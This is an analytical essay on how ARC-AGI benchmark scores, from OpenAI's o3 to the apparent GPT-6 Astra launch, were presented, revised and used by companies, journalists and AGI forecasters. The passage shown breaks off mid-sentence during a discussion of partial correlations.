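When OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024, Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, joined the livestream to present the model's ARC-AGI-1 scores of 75.7% and 87.5%. He compared the higher score with a human level of about 85%, which was also the target for the foundation's Grand Prize. Other available human scores ranged from about 60% for the average person in the study by LeGris and colleagues to 98% for one of the first two people to take the private test.

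Chollet wrote on the same day that passing the test did not amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. The score received more attention than this caution. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the benchmark result had led some people to ask immediately whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In an interview that Bloomberg published in January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that o3 had passed the ARC-AGI challenge with no custom work. The headline of *Sam Altman*, a PYMNTS article about the interview, included the words "OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold".

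In just over two weeks, the score set as a prize target was described first as human-level and then as a threshold for AGI. By then, the claims no longer mentioned that the 87.5% run used 172 times as much computing as the 75.7% run, or that OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public training set. Altman's "no custom work" is defensible if he meant that OpenAI had not built a separate model for the test, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that o3 had never been trained on such puzzles.

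### What "verified" meant for Gemini 3 Deep Think

In its November 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, Google reported as one of its main results that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Google presented this as a demonstration that the model could solve novel challenges. It noted beside the score that the model could run code and that ARC Prize had verified the result. ARC Prize's leaderboard also listed the cost, about $77 per task.

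Verification supports only part of Google's claim. It means that ARC Prize ran the model on hidden tasks, but whether those tasks were novel to the model also depends on its training. ARC Prize later noticed ARC's color code in Deep Think's reasoning and concluded that the training data had included a good deal of ARC material. Google was more careful about AGI, calling Gemini 3 another big step on the path toward it without claiming to have reached it.

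### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its written claims were about tests and tasks. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company called Astra the world's most intelligent model and said it "saturates" three benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, but did not claim that it was AGI.

"Saturates" was true only with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra still had plenty of room to improve.

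OpenAI also chose the most dramatic result from a mixed set. Its own tables show smaller gains elsewhere:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (different harnesses) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The last row is a broad index that combines many tests. Astra barely improved on Sol there, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. The small gains on the first two rows are partly a ceiling effect, but the index scores were well below the maximum. OpenAI put ARC-AGI-3 in the opening paragraphs of the post and the index scores in a table near the end.

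The post also includes an endorsement from Kamradt, who called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested and wrote that it was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI appeared only in the foundation's own post, where it noted that it had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* left out Kamradt's last three words and described Astra as a system that "reaches human parity on novel problem-solving". The omission matters because Kamradt had compared move counts in a set of small games with fixed rules, while the article made a claim about unfamiliar problems in general.

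### What Brockman told reporters

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than the launch post. At the press briefing he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He also suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival, but he left the decision to his listeners. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

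Headlines omitted most of these qualifications. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman was stating a personal belief, but its headline attributed his closing line to the company. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) included his remark that readers should decide for themselves, but its headline omitted it.

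Brockman supported his view mainly by citing computer use, in which the model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that he considered this a possible start of the "AGI era". Brockman told reporters that Astra could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. According to Franzen, Brockman traced the idea to OpenAI's earliest days, when researchers discussed training an agent on the same inputs and outputs that people use.

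The benchmark was part of the launch publicity. Brockman posted that day that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", as the Australian publication Information Age noted. But The Next Web overstated the benchmark's role when it wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score".

Computer use is more relevant than puzzles to OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, since a lot of paid work happens in ordinary software, but the launch post's results for it were less dramatic. On an offline part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 70.2% and Sol 65.7%. Astra's advantage over Sol was clearer in speed, at about 40 minutes per task compared with 75. A 2.4-point lead over a rival's existing model is weak evidence that a new era has begun, unless Brockman was relying on abilities that this test doesn't measure.

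### What Altman said about AGI

Two days before the launch, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast Sources, in an episode scheduled for release on 1 September. Information Age reports that he also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would have no significance.

Altman gave a different reason for linking Astra with AGI. At a preview for important customers, he predicted that it would be the first model to invent new things in a way that mattered, and called this "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). OpenAI's two most prominent leaders used "AGI" for different abilities in the same week. ARC-AGI-3 measures neither invention nor computer use, so its score could not have shown whether either man was right.

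### The comparison between 99.9% and 7.8%

The most widely repeated comparison from the launch was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Both are real scores on the semi-private games, but Astra's came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The difference therefore reflects both the improvement in the model and the effect of better memory.

OpenAI's table put Astra's and Sol's scores side by side. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had used a harness that "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but did not explain there how those settings would have affected Sol's score. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a forum discussion of the launch started by kibae, another user quoted a sentence from OpenAI's scorecard estimating that Sol would score about 30% with the same harness. The footnote in the 5 September version of the post doesn't include that estimate.

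It is plausible, because Sol had scored 38.3% with those two settings on the public games in July. Here are the possible comparisons:

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction for both | about 30% (estimate) | 99.9% | about 70 |
| Standard for Sol, Provider Adapter for Astra | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 |

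Either fair comparison shows a very large improvement. The mixed one adds between 22 and 37 points to it.

OpenAI had good reason to know this, because in July it had published a post arguing that the Standard harness badly understated Sol's ability. In September it used the same low score, 7.8%, as the baseline for its new model, Astra. That appears to be Sol's only verified score on these games, but if that is why OpenAI used it, the matching figure for Astra was its verified score of 62.7%. Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, in the same row of the table, has the same problem.

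Forlini's launch article also set the scores side by side, and Fortune updated it the next day to clarify the test conditions. The Next Web acknowledged that its launch coverage had made the comparison without a caveat. Reporters could have avoided the mistake, because ARC Prize published both scores on the day of the launch. Buntz (2026) mentioned both results that day in the headline of *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

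The Next Web repeated the mistake in the same article that corrected the comparison. It wrote that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The 30.2% comes from the semi-private games, whereas Franzen reports that Nvidia's perfect result was on the 25 public ones.

### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI altered several numbers in its launch post within hours. It published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and put it back up later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post.

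| Result | First version | About 5:20 p.m. | Version of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, OpenAI's new ExploitBench test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

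The changes to FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, temporarily made Astra's lead look larger, while the change to ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, made it look smaller. OpenAI also raised two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark. All five numbers in the table eventually returned to their original values, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan to inflate them. The changes suggest that OpenAI had not decided how to measure some of its headline results when it announced them.

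OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the changes were meant to give its best estimate of performance. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy objected that a company can rerun tests quickly when a better number would help its marketing, and that OpenAI had published hardly any details of its hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, considered late changes normal but wanted companies to explain each revision.

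The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI gave reporters before the launch to 99.9% in the post. The choice of reasoning effort could explain the difference. In ARC Prize's table of results, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, the best of six settings. OpenAI states in the post that it reports the highest score at any effort. Picking the best of the six runs added 1.3 points, much less than the 37 points between the two widely quoted scores.

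Forlini gives the published score as 99.99%, and The Next Web repeats that figure. ARC Prize's table and the 5 September version of OpenAI's post both list 99.9%.

### Huang's declaration and Marcus's reply

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, answered within hours, according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article by the research consultancy Forrester. He objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

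Huang had an obvious commercial interest. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such declaration of the year. The two declarations conflict, because the first, which cited the popularity of AI agents, implied that AGI had arrived before Astra.

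Forrester agreed with Huang's conclusion but used a definition of AGI it had written in August 2025: software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. It judged that Astra now met the lowest of its four stages, relying on ARC-AGI-3 for two of the three abilities.

Forrester's account of the test is partly wrong. Forrester states that leading models were scoring only 1% before Astra, although Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% in July. It also describes Astra as scoring 62.7% in ARC Prize's harness and writing its own Python libraries while playing, which reads as if one system had done both in one test. Astra wrote those libraries in PRO-LONG, not in the Standard harness. Forrester's point about tool-building still holds, because Astra can build tools when it has somewhere to run them.

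Other researchers objected to inferring AGI from the test. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are a small part of human intelligence. He doubted there would ever be a single test for a general ability. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge whether Astra qualifies.

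### A definition with ten abilities

One group had already tried to supply a definition that people could test. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, including Marcus, published *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they borrow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence and divides human ability into a larger number of broad skills. They score a model on ten of these, each worth 10 points:

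| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The group calls fluid reasoning "on-the-spot reasoning". Solving every puzzle of this kind would have raised GPT-5's total from 57 to 60. A perfect ARC-AGI-3 score could not show that a model was AGI under this definition, although the games probably also draw on working memory and visual processing.

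GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage corresponds to a limitation that Forrester noticed in Astra, whose learning in a game "dies with the run". The Provider Adapter helps a model remember what happened earlier in the same game, but it doesn't give the model a skill it can still use the following week.

The definition also has weaknesses. Its equal weights are a choice, and a total score can hide the complete lack of one ability. Its categories come from research on people, in whom these abilities tend to occur together, and Chollet warned in 2019 that tests designed for people can mislead when a machine takes them. Still, the table makes disagreements more specific, because readers can ask someone who thinks Astra is AGI which of the ten rows it has completed.

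Forrester accuses Marcus of abandoning this definition for ten harder requirements that he set out in a bet. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't answer Marcus's criticism of Huang, who had offered no definition.

### ARC Prize's own headline

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, its announcement said, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% is what a panel of testers achieved between them, while the 0.26% is the score of a single model. A reader would naturally but wrongly assume that a typical person gets 100%.

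The foundation's September wording, that humans "can solve 100% of the environments", was better. If OpenAI's later estimate of 48% for the average tester is right, the slogan overstated that tester's score by about a factor of two, but there was still a gap between humans and AI models.

ARC Prize also interpreted the gap, saying that existing systems could carry out instructions but could not yet "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt". At the time, its harness was deleting the models' private reasoning after every move, which caused some of the gap. ARC Prize didn't know in March how much this mattered, but it stated its interpretation without reservation.

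The announcement also claims that earlier versions "predicted and tracked" major breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents. "Tracked" is fair, since the ARC-AGI-1 score jumped when o3 appeared, but "predicted" is harder to defend. Scores had stayed close to zero for years and rose only after the breakthrough, so they did not indicate in advance when it would happen.

For the launch, the foundation offered more than $2 million in prizes across two contests and held an evening event in San Francisco where Chollet and Altman discussed how to measure progress toward AGI. Companies can't win the prize money with their commercial models, so a high score brings them publicity instead.

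### Incentives, and whether they changed a result

When ARC Prize announced its verification program, it listed promotion at product launches and fundraising by young startups among the reasons companies want its scores. Information Age reported that investors valued OpenAI at more than $852 billion and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

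The ARC Prize foundation has an interest in people seeing its test as hard, important and relevant to AGI (which is part of the test's name), because that attracts contestants and donors. A very low score when the test launches helps create this impression, and so does a sudden rise later. ARC Prize also needs companies to cooperate. It published its Astra results on the day the model launched, so OpenAI must have given it access beforehand. If the foundation wants early access to the next model, it has a reason to avoid offending the company that makes it.

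In the same announcement, ARC Prize welcomed five AI laboratories as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. It promised to spend their donations on more and better games, technical infrastructure and access for researchers, and said that donating has no effect on verification. It also set up an academic panel to audit its testing process. The first four members were Todd Gureckis, Guy Van den Broeck, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. Two of them have done independent work on these puzzles. Gureckis co-wrote the H-ARC study of human test-takers, and Mitchell helped create ConceptARC.

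Several of ARC Prize's decisions favored the companies. It relaxed the human baseline in April, introduced the Provider Adapter after OpenAI complained about the original harness, and let the Astra runs exceed its $10,000 limit. It also supplied a sales announcement with praise from Kamradt. But the first two changes have reasonable technical explanations and apply to every company, and the adapter later raised scores for Anthropic's and Google's models too. The spending exception is harder to assess without knowing whether ARC Prize would make it for a smaller laboratory.

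Other decisions by ARC Prize went against the companies' interests. It published the 62.7% alongside the 99.9%, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". It also published evidence that cast doubt on the Deep Think score it had verified. No public evidence shows that a donation changed a verified score.

Two other cases in the industry gave stronger grounds for suspicion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which o3 scored just over 25% at its launch, and had apparently told the test's developer, Epoch AI, not to disclose the funding until then. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it. This failure of disclosure doesn't prove that the score was wrong. In the second case, Meta faced reports in 2025 that it had published scores for Llama 4 from an internal version of the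 model. Meta denied this, but Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the scores.

ARC Prize announced its sponsors and runs the verified tests itself, which partly protects against both problems. Outsiders still can't repeat a run on the hidden games, and the panel reviews the process rather than each score. If a company influenced a decision such as how much to spend on a run or which harness to add, the published score would still be accurate and the audit might find nothing wrong.

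## How forecasters use the scores

Forecasters use puzzle scores in several ways. An expert may revise a personal timeline estimate in response to a score, and a commentator may base an argument on a very low or very high one. Prediction sites take forecasts of when a score will pass a threshold, and research groups combine many tests into one index. Some prominent forecasts don't use the puzzles.

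### Chollet's forecasts

François Chollet has changed his forecast several times while building the tests. In August 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. In March 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, he suggested AGI would arrive in the early 2030s, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7. He moved the date earlier again after GPT-6 Astra's results in September, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a summary of a report by The Decoder.

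Chollet shortened his forecast in August even though he thought larger models were no longer the way to reach intelligence. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes this view. But he also saw researchers turning to systems that adapt to new problems and develop their own solutions, much as a programmer does. In January 2025 he had written that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed some fluid intelligence but revealed little about how much. He had long thought language models lacked this ability, so its appearance, even in a weak form, probably explains much of the shorter forecast.

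Five years from August 2025 is August 2030, so Chollet's March forecast was no earlier than his previous one and perhaps slightly later. Commercial models had made most of their progress on ARC-AGI-2 between the two forecasts. Chollet believed that OpenAI had spent heavily on training for that test, which may be why the higher scores did not lead him to predict an earlier date.

The March forecast also used the test series to estimate a timeline, which would end once nobody could design another version that people find easy and AI can't solve. If the foundation releases ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 as planned and a new version every year after that, ARC-AGI-7 would arrive in 2030, and models would then need some time to solve it. That fits "the early 2030s". The timeline is not very reliable, however, because the foundation chooses when to release each version and how hard to make it.

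Chollet's reason in September was how quickly Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3. A user in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex quoted his account. When the test was released, Chollet was asked when a leading model would saturate it, and he guessed about a year, depending on how heavily companies targeted it. Astra did it in about half that time. Pixel Magazine also mentions Astra's efficiency but gives no new date for AGI.

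Chollet's shorter forecast did not mean he thought AGI had arrived. In a September post that he helped review, ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but declined to call it AGI.

A single informal guess that is wrong by a factor of two is fairly weak evidence about the pace of AI in general. Another user in the discussion asked whether six months and a year were really so different. Chollet's answer also allowed for a faster rise if OpenAI trained Astra on large numbers of similar games. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, but if so, the result should have surprised him less.

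Chollet can use evidence that a score leaves out, such as replays and the notes Astra kept while playing. But he has not published a rule for turning this evidence into a date, so other people can't check whether he moved his forecast by the right amount.

### The argument from low scores

In spring 2025, two posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, used ARC-AGI-2 scores to argue against expecting AGI soon. One predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. That spring, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the test and its smaller o4-mini scored 2.4%.

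The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and ordinary people can solve many of them. The argument is that a system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve them too, so one that fails almost all of them does not have it. But according to the posts, even a score of 100% would not show that a system was AGI.

One post made the same point with hangman. Its author played against o4-mini, which chose the word "butterfly" and then said it contained no B. The author took this as a sign that the model was far from AGI, but would not have taken a well-played game as a sign that AGI had arrived.

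This shows at most that the models of 2025 were not AGI. A conclusion about 2030 also requires a claim about how fast models are improving. The posts described the improvement since GPT-4 as moderate and pointed out that a series of GPT models had scored about zero on ARC-AGI-2. They added that if models can't handle unfamiliar problems, that would explain both their low scores on the puzzles and their small effect on jobs and productivity. The strongest version of the argument is therefore that several kinds of evidence point to the same missing ability, and that progress on this ability is slow.

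Readers raised several objections at the time. One was that ARC Prize had selected tasks that existing models failed, so low scores a few weeks after the release were weak evidence. Another reader noted that scores had risen from 0.8% for a version of o1 to 4% for a version of o3 in about a year, which is more than two doublings. The author replied that almost anything can double quickly from a small start, and that a person who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow has not begun a long-term trend. The reply is fair, but scores that close to zero were an equally poor basis for predicting slow progress.

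A third reader suggested that the models had not yet "grokked" the puzzles and might jump to very high scores within a generation or two, as they had on other tests. This prediction was close, as a leading commercial model scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026, about a year after the posts.

The posts were right that o3 was not AGI, and their forecast for 2030 is still open. But they had also proposed judging the speed of progress by the scores, with a high score showing incremental progress toward AGI and several more years of low scores showing slow progress. By that standard, o3's high score counted against their view. A high score can't prove AGI, but it can be evidence for an early date.

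The next version of the test prompted a similar reaction. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from spring 2026, discussed the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both below 1%. Its author had expected low scores but was surprised by how low they were. By September, Astra had closed most or all of the gap, depending on the harness.

Another post on the EA Forum complained more generally that developers design benchmarks so that language models can solve them, which makes the models look better than they are. ARC-AGI has the opposite bias at launch. A forecaster who combined the two kinds of test without allowing for these biases might conclude that AI had nearly mastered one set of abilities and barely started on another, when the difference came partly from how people chose the tasks.

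High scores have led to an equally quick conclusion in the other direction. On Hacker News, intenex noticed that OpenAI had compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a misleading way, but still thought that Astra was "probably effectively AGI". Intenex reasoned that a model had now saturated the best-known test of progress toward AGI, even though its makers had repeatedly made it harder. Another user replied that the tests had only ever been meant to expose gaps between people and current AI. The EA Forum posts had the better argument on this point, because once failure on an easy task has revealed a gap, success shows only that this particular gap has closed.

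### Questions with a threshold and a deadline

Prediction sites such as Metaculus and Manifold ask people how likely an event is by a given date. A forecast in this form is easier to check than Chollet's "early 2030s", provided that the question says exactly what will count. Suppose a question asked whether AI would score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. In early December, the answer would have depended on the resolution terms, which are the rules for deciding the outcome:

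| What counts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A verified score for a commercial model in either official setup | Yes, since September (99.9%) |
| A verified score with the Standard harness | Not yet (best score 81.2%) |
| Any system on the public games | Yes, since July at the latest (about 99%) |
| An entry in the 2026 offline competition | No (winning score 72.56%) |

The third version of the question would be nearly useless as a forecast, because a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made.

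The o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, above the 85% target for the Grand Prize, but it could not win because the prize was reserved for systems that ran offline within a fixed budget. A forecasting question about the score would have had a different answer from one about the prize, even though many people would have treated both as questions about whether AI had solved ARC-AGI.

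Questions on prediction sites can specify different hidden tasks, harnesses and budgets, so someone could give one question a probability of 80% and another 20% without changing their view of how fast AI is improving. A reader needs to know these terms before using a question's probability in a timelines forecast. A question about ARC-AGI-3 should also state which scoring rules apply, because ARC Prize changed the human baseline three weeks after launch.

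Chollet's estimate of about a year was a prediction of this kind, but without a probability or precise terms. In a February post that another Hacker News user quoted, he gave the same estimate and said that leading models did very poorly "with a minimal harness". He also warned that scores would rise fast if large laboratories targeted the test. If he meant saturation with a minimal harness, his prediction had not come true by December, when no model had reached 85% with the Standard harness, but the year was not yet over. His claim that progress was twice as fast as he had expected holds only if scores obtained with the Provider Adapter count.

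Counting it is reasonable, but a well-written question would have settled in advance whether it counts. That choice determines whether the forecast was clearly too slow or might still turn out about right.

### Many benchmarks in one index

A forecaster can reduce the influence of any one test by combining many, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. In early September, Pixel Magazine reported that the index combined more than 50 benchmarks and gave Astra 169 points, ahead of 267 other models.

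The index uses a method that psychologists developed for exams in which people answer different questions. It assumes that each model has one level of ability and each benchmark has one level of difficulty. The expected score depends on the distance between them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

Here *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula gives logit(score) = s × (A − D), so the logit of the expected score rises linearly with ability.

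A computer searches for the ability and difficulty values that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the recorded ones. Because it estimates all the values together, it can compare two models that were given different tests, as long as each has some tests in common with other models.

The formula uses only differences between *A* and *D*, so the points have no natural zero or unit, and Epoch had to choose a scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. If Epoch has kept that scale, Astra's score of 169 is a gain of 19 points over GPT-5 in about 13 months, compared with 20 points in the previous 14 months. Progress on the index therefore appears fairly steady over a period in which ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from near zero to near the maximum.

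In an index of this kind, the influence of an ARC-AGI result depends on the score itself, whereas in a simple average of 50 tests each would count for 2%. A small change in ability changes the expected score by an amount proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. This amount is largest at 50% and almost zero at either end of the scale. If the fit minimizes squared errors, as is usual, the result's influence on the model's estimated ability is proportional to the square of *p* × (1 − *p*).

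The table shows what this would mean for ARC-AGI-3 scores, assuming that each score is close to its expected value and that *s* stays the same.

| ARC-AGI-3 score | Model and setup | Influence compared with a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | best model at launch | 0.01% |
| 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard harness | 8% |
| 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 71% |
| 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 88% |
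| 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | less than 0.01% |

If Epoch had added ARC-AGI-3 to the index in March, the scores below 1% would hardly have changed any model's rating, because the calculation would have assigned the test a high difficulty instead. This protects a forecaster from reading too much into a low launch score, but a new test also adds very little information to the index until some model begins to solve it.

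The choice of harness matters even more here than in a headline. Astra's 62.7% would help forecasters estimate its ability quite precisely. The 99.9% would show only that its ability was far above the difficulty of the games, because a slightly better or worse model would have scored almost the same.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that each model has only one ability. Astra scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but about the same on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A single number can't represent both results, so the fit treats part of the difference as error. If learning to play an unfamiliar game is a separate ability, the index will hide an improvement in it.

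Missing results can also affect the ranking. Epoch's index put Astra clearly first, while Artificial Analysis put it behind Claude Fable 5.1. Pixel Magazine notes that Epoch then had only one programming result for Astra, measured at a medium reasoning level, and that Fable 5.1 led on almost all the programming tests. Astra was stronger in mathematics, knowledge and puzzles. An index that allows missing results doesn't penalize a model for tests it hasn't taken, so Astra's first place may have depended partly on which results were available in its first week.

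A forecaster can extend the index's trend line into the future, but must also decide what score would count as AGI. The formula does not define that score, so even a perfect index would not produce a date for AGI by itself.

### Forecasts that leave the puzzles out

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does not use ARC-AGI scores as an input to its timelines models. These models estimate when AI will be able to automate the work of AI companies, starting with programming. The group pays special attention to this milestone because AI could then speed up its own development, and later milestones might follow quickly.

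The group's April 2025 forecast used two methods to estimate when AI would reach this point. The first extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the task length that the forecasters thought a fully capable AI programmer would need to handle. The second estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, then added time for features of real research that those tidy tasks lack, such as large codebases and slow feedback. The group's later model still uses time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding, and adds the effect of AI on the speed of research.

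These inputs resemble the work that the group wants to forecast, so fewer steps separate the measurement from the conclusion. A time horizon is also easier to extrapolate than a percentage because it has no maximum. And forecasters can at least argue about what time horizon an AI programmer needs, whereas there is no obvious way to say what ARC-AGI-3 score it needs.

However, forecasts that leave out the puzzles could miss a weakness in the models. Companies train their models intensively on software tasks, so a model could do well on those while remaining poor at learning something unfamiliar. If research turns out to depend on that ability, a forecast based on software tasks would be too early, and a test like ARC-AGI-3 might have revealed the weakness beforehand.

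Other forecasters have made similar choices. Ryan Greenblatt built one of the strongest early entries for ARC-AGI-1, but his *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) relied on time horizons instead. He had seen plausible arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but he found that the actual pace was somewhat above the historical trend, without any very large jumps. This counted against the fastest scenarios in the same month that Chollet halved his estimate. Both could be right, because Chollet had started from a much later date and was watching for a different ability.

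More recent arguments rely even less on tests. The argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does not depend on any ARC-AGI score. It starts from an investigation by METR into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed this threshold already, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

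Forecasters can also expect rapid progress on games and still disagree widely about other AI milestones. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a November conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040, about 13 years later.

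### Which routes anticipated the 2026 rise

Chollet's forecast came closest. Before the launch, he expected leading models to go from very low scores to saturation in about a year, while many readers took the low scores as a sign of a lasting weakness. If the Provider Adapter counts, his forecast was too slow by about half. He had also warned that scores would rise faster if companies targeted the test, though it remains unclear whether they did.

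Forecasters who argued from low scores did worst on two consecutive versions of the test. They mistakenly treated the size of a gap as a guide to how long it would last. The forecaster who predicted a sudden jump on ARC-AGI-2 understood the pattern better, but gave no date more specific than "a generation or two".

The method behind Epoch's index could not have predicted much in March, when every score was near zero. By late July it could have done better. From GPT-5.5 through Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5, the leading score on the Standard harness rose by an average of about 1.5 logits with each new leading model. Another increase of that size would have taken the score from 30.2% to about 67%, and Astra scored 62.7%. This calculation is made in hindsight, and it could not have predicted when the next model would appear. It would also have missed the 99.9% score, which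 depended on a change of harness as well as a better model.

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores fits the AI Futures Project forecasters' general expectation of fast progress, but it does not test their models. The models include no prediction about ARC-AGI-3, and a slow rise would not have refuted them either, because puzzle scores do not affect the models' dates.

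## Do the scores predict autonomy in real work?

Forecasters who use puzzle scores usually want to predict real-world autonomy, the ability to do long, open-ended work to a usable standard without human steering. For the scores to help, models with high scores must do such work better than other models of about the same age and general capability. If they outperform only older and weaker models, a forecaster would learn as much from the release date or a broad index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

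A partial correlation measures this. An ordinary correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. The partial version removes the part that a third measure accounts for:

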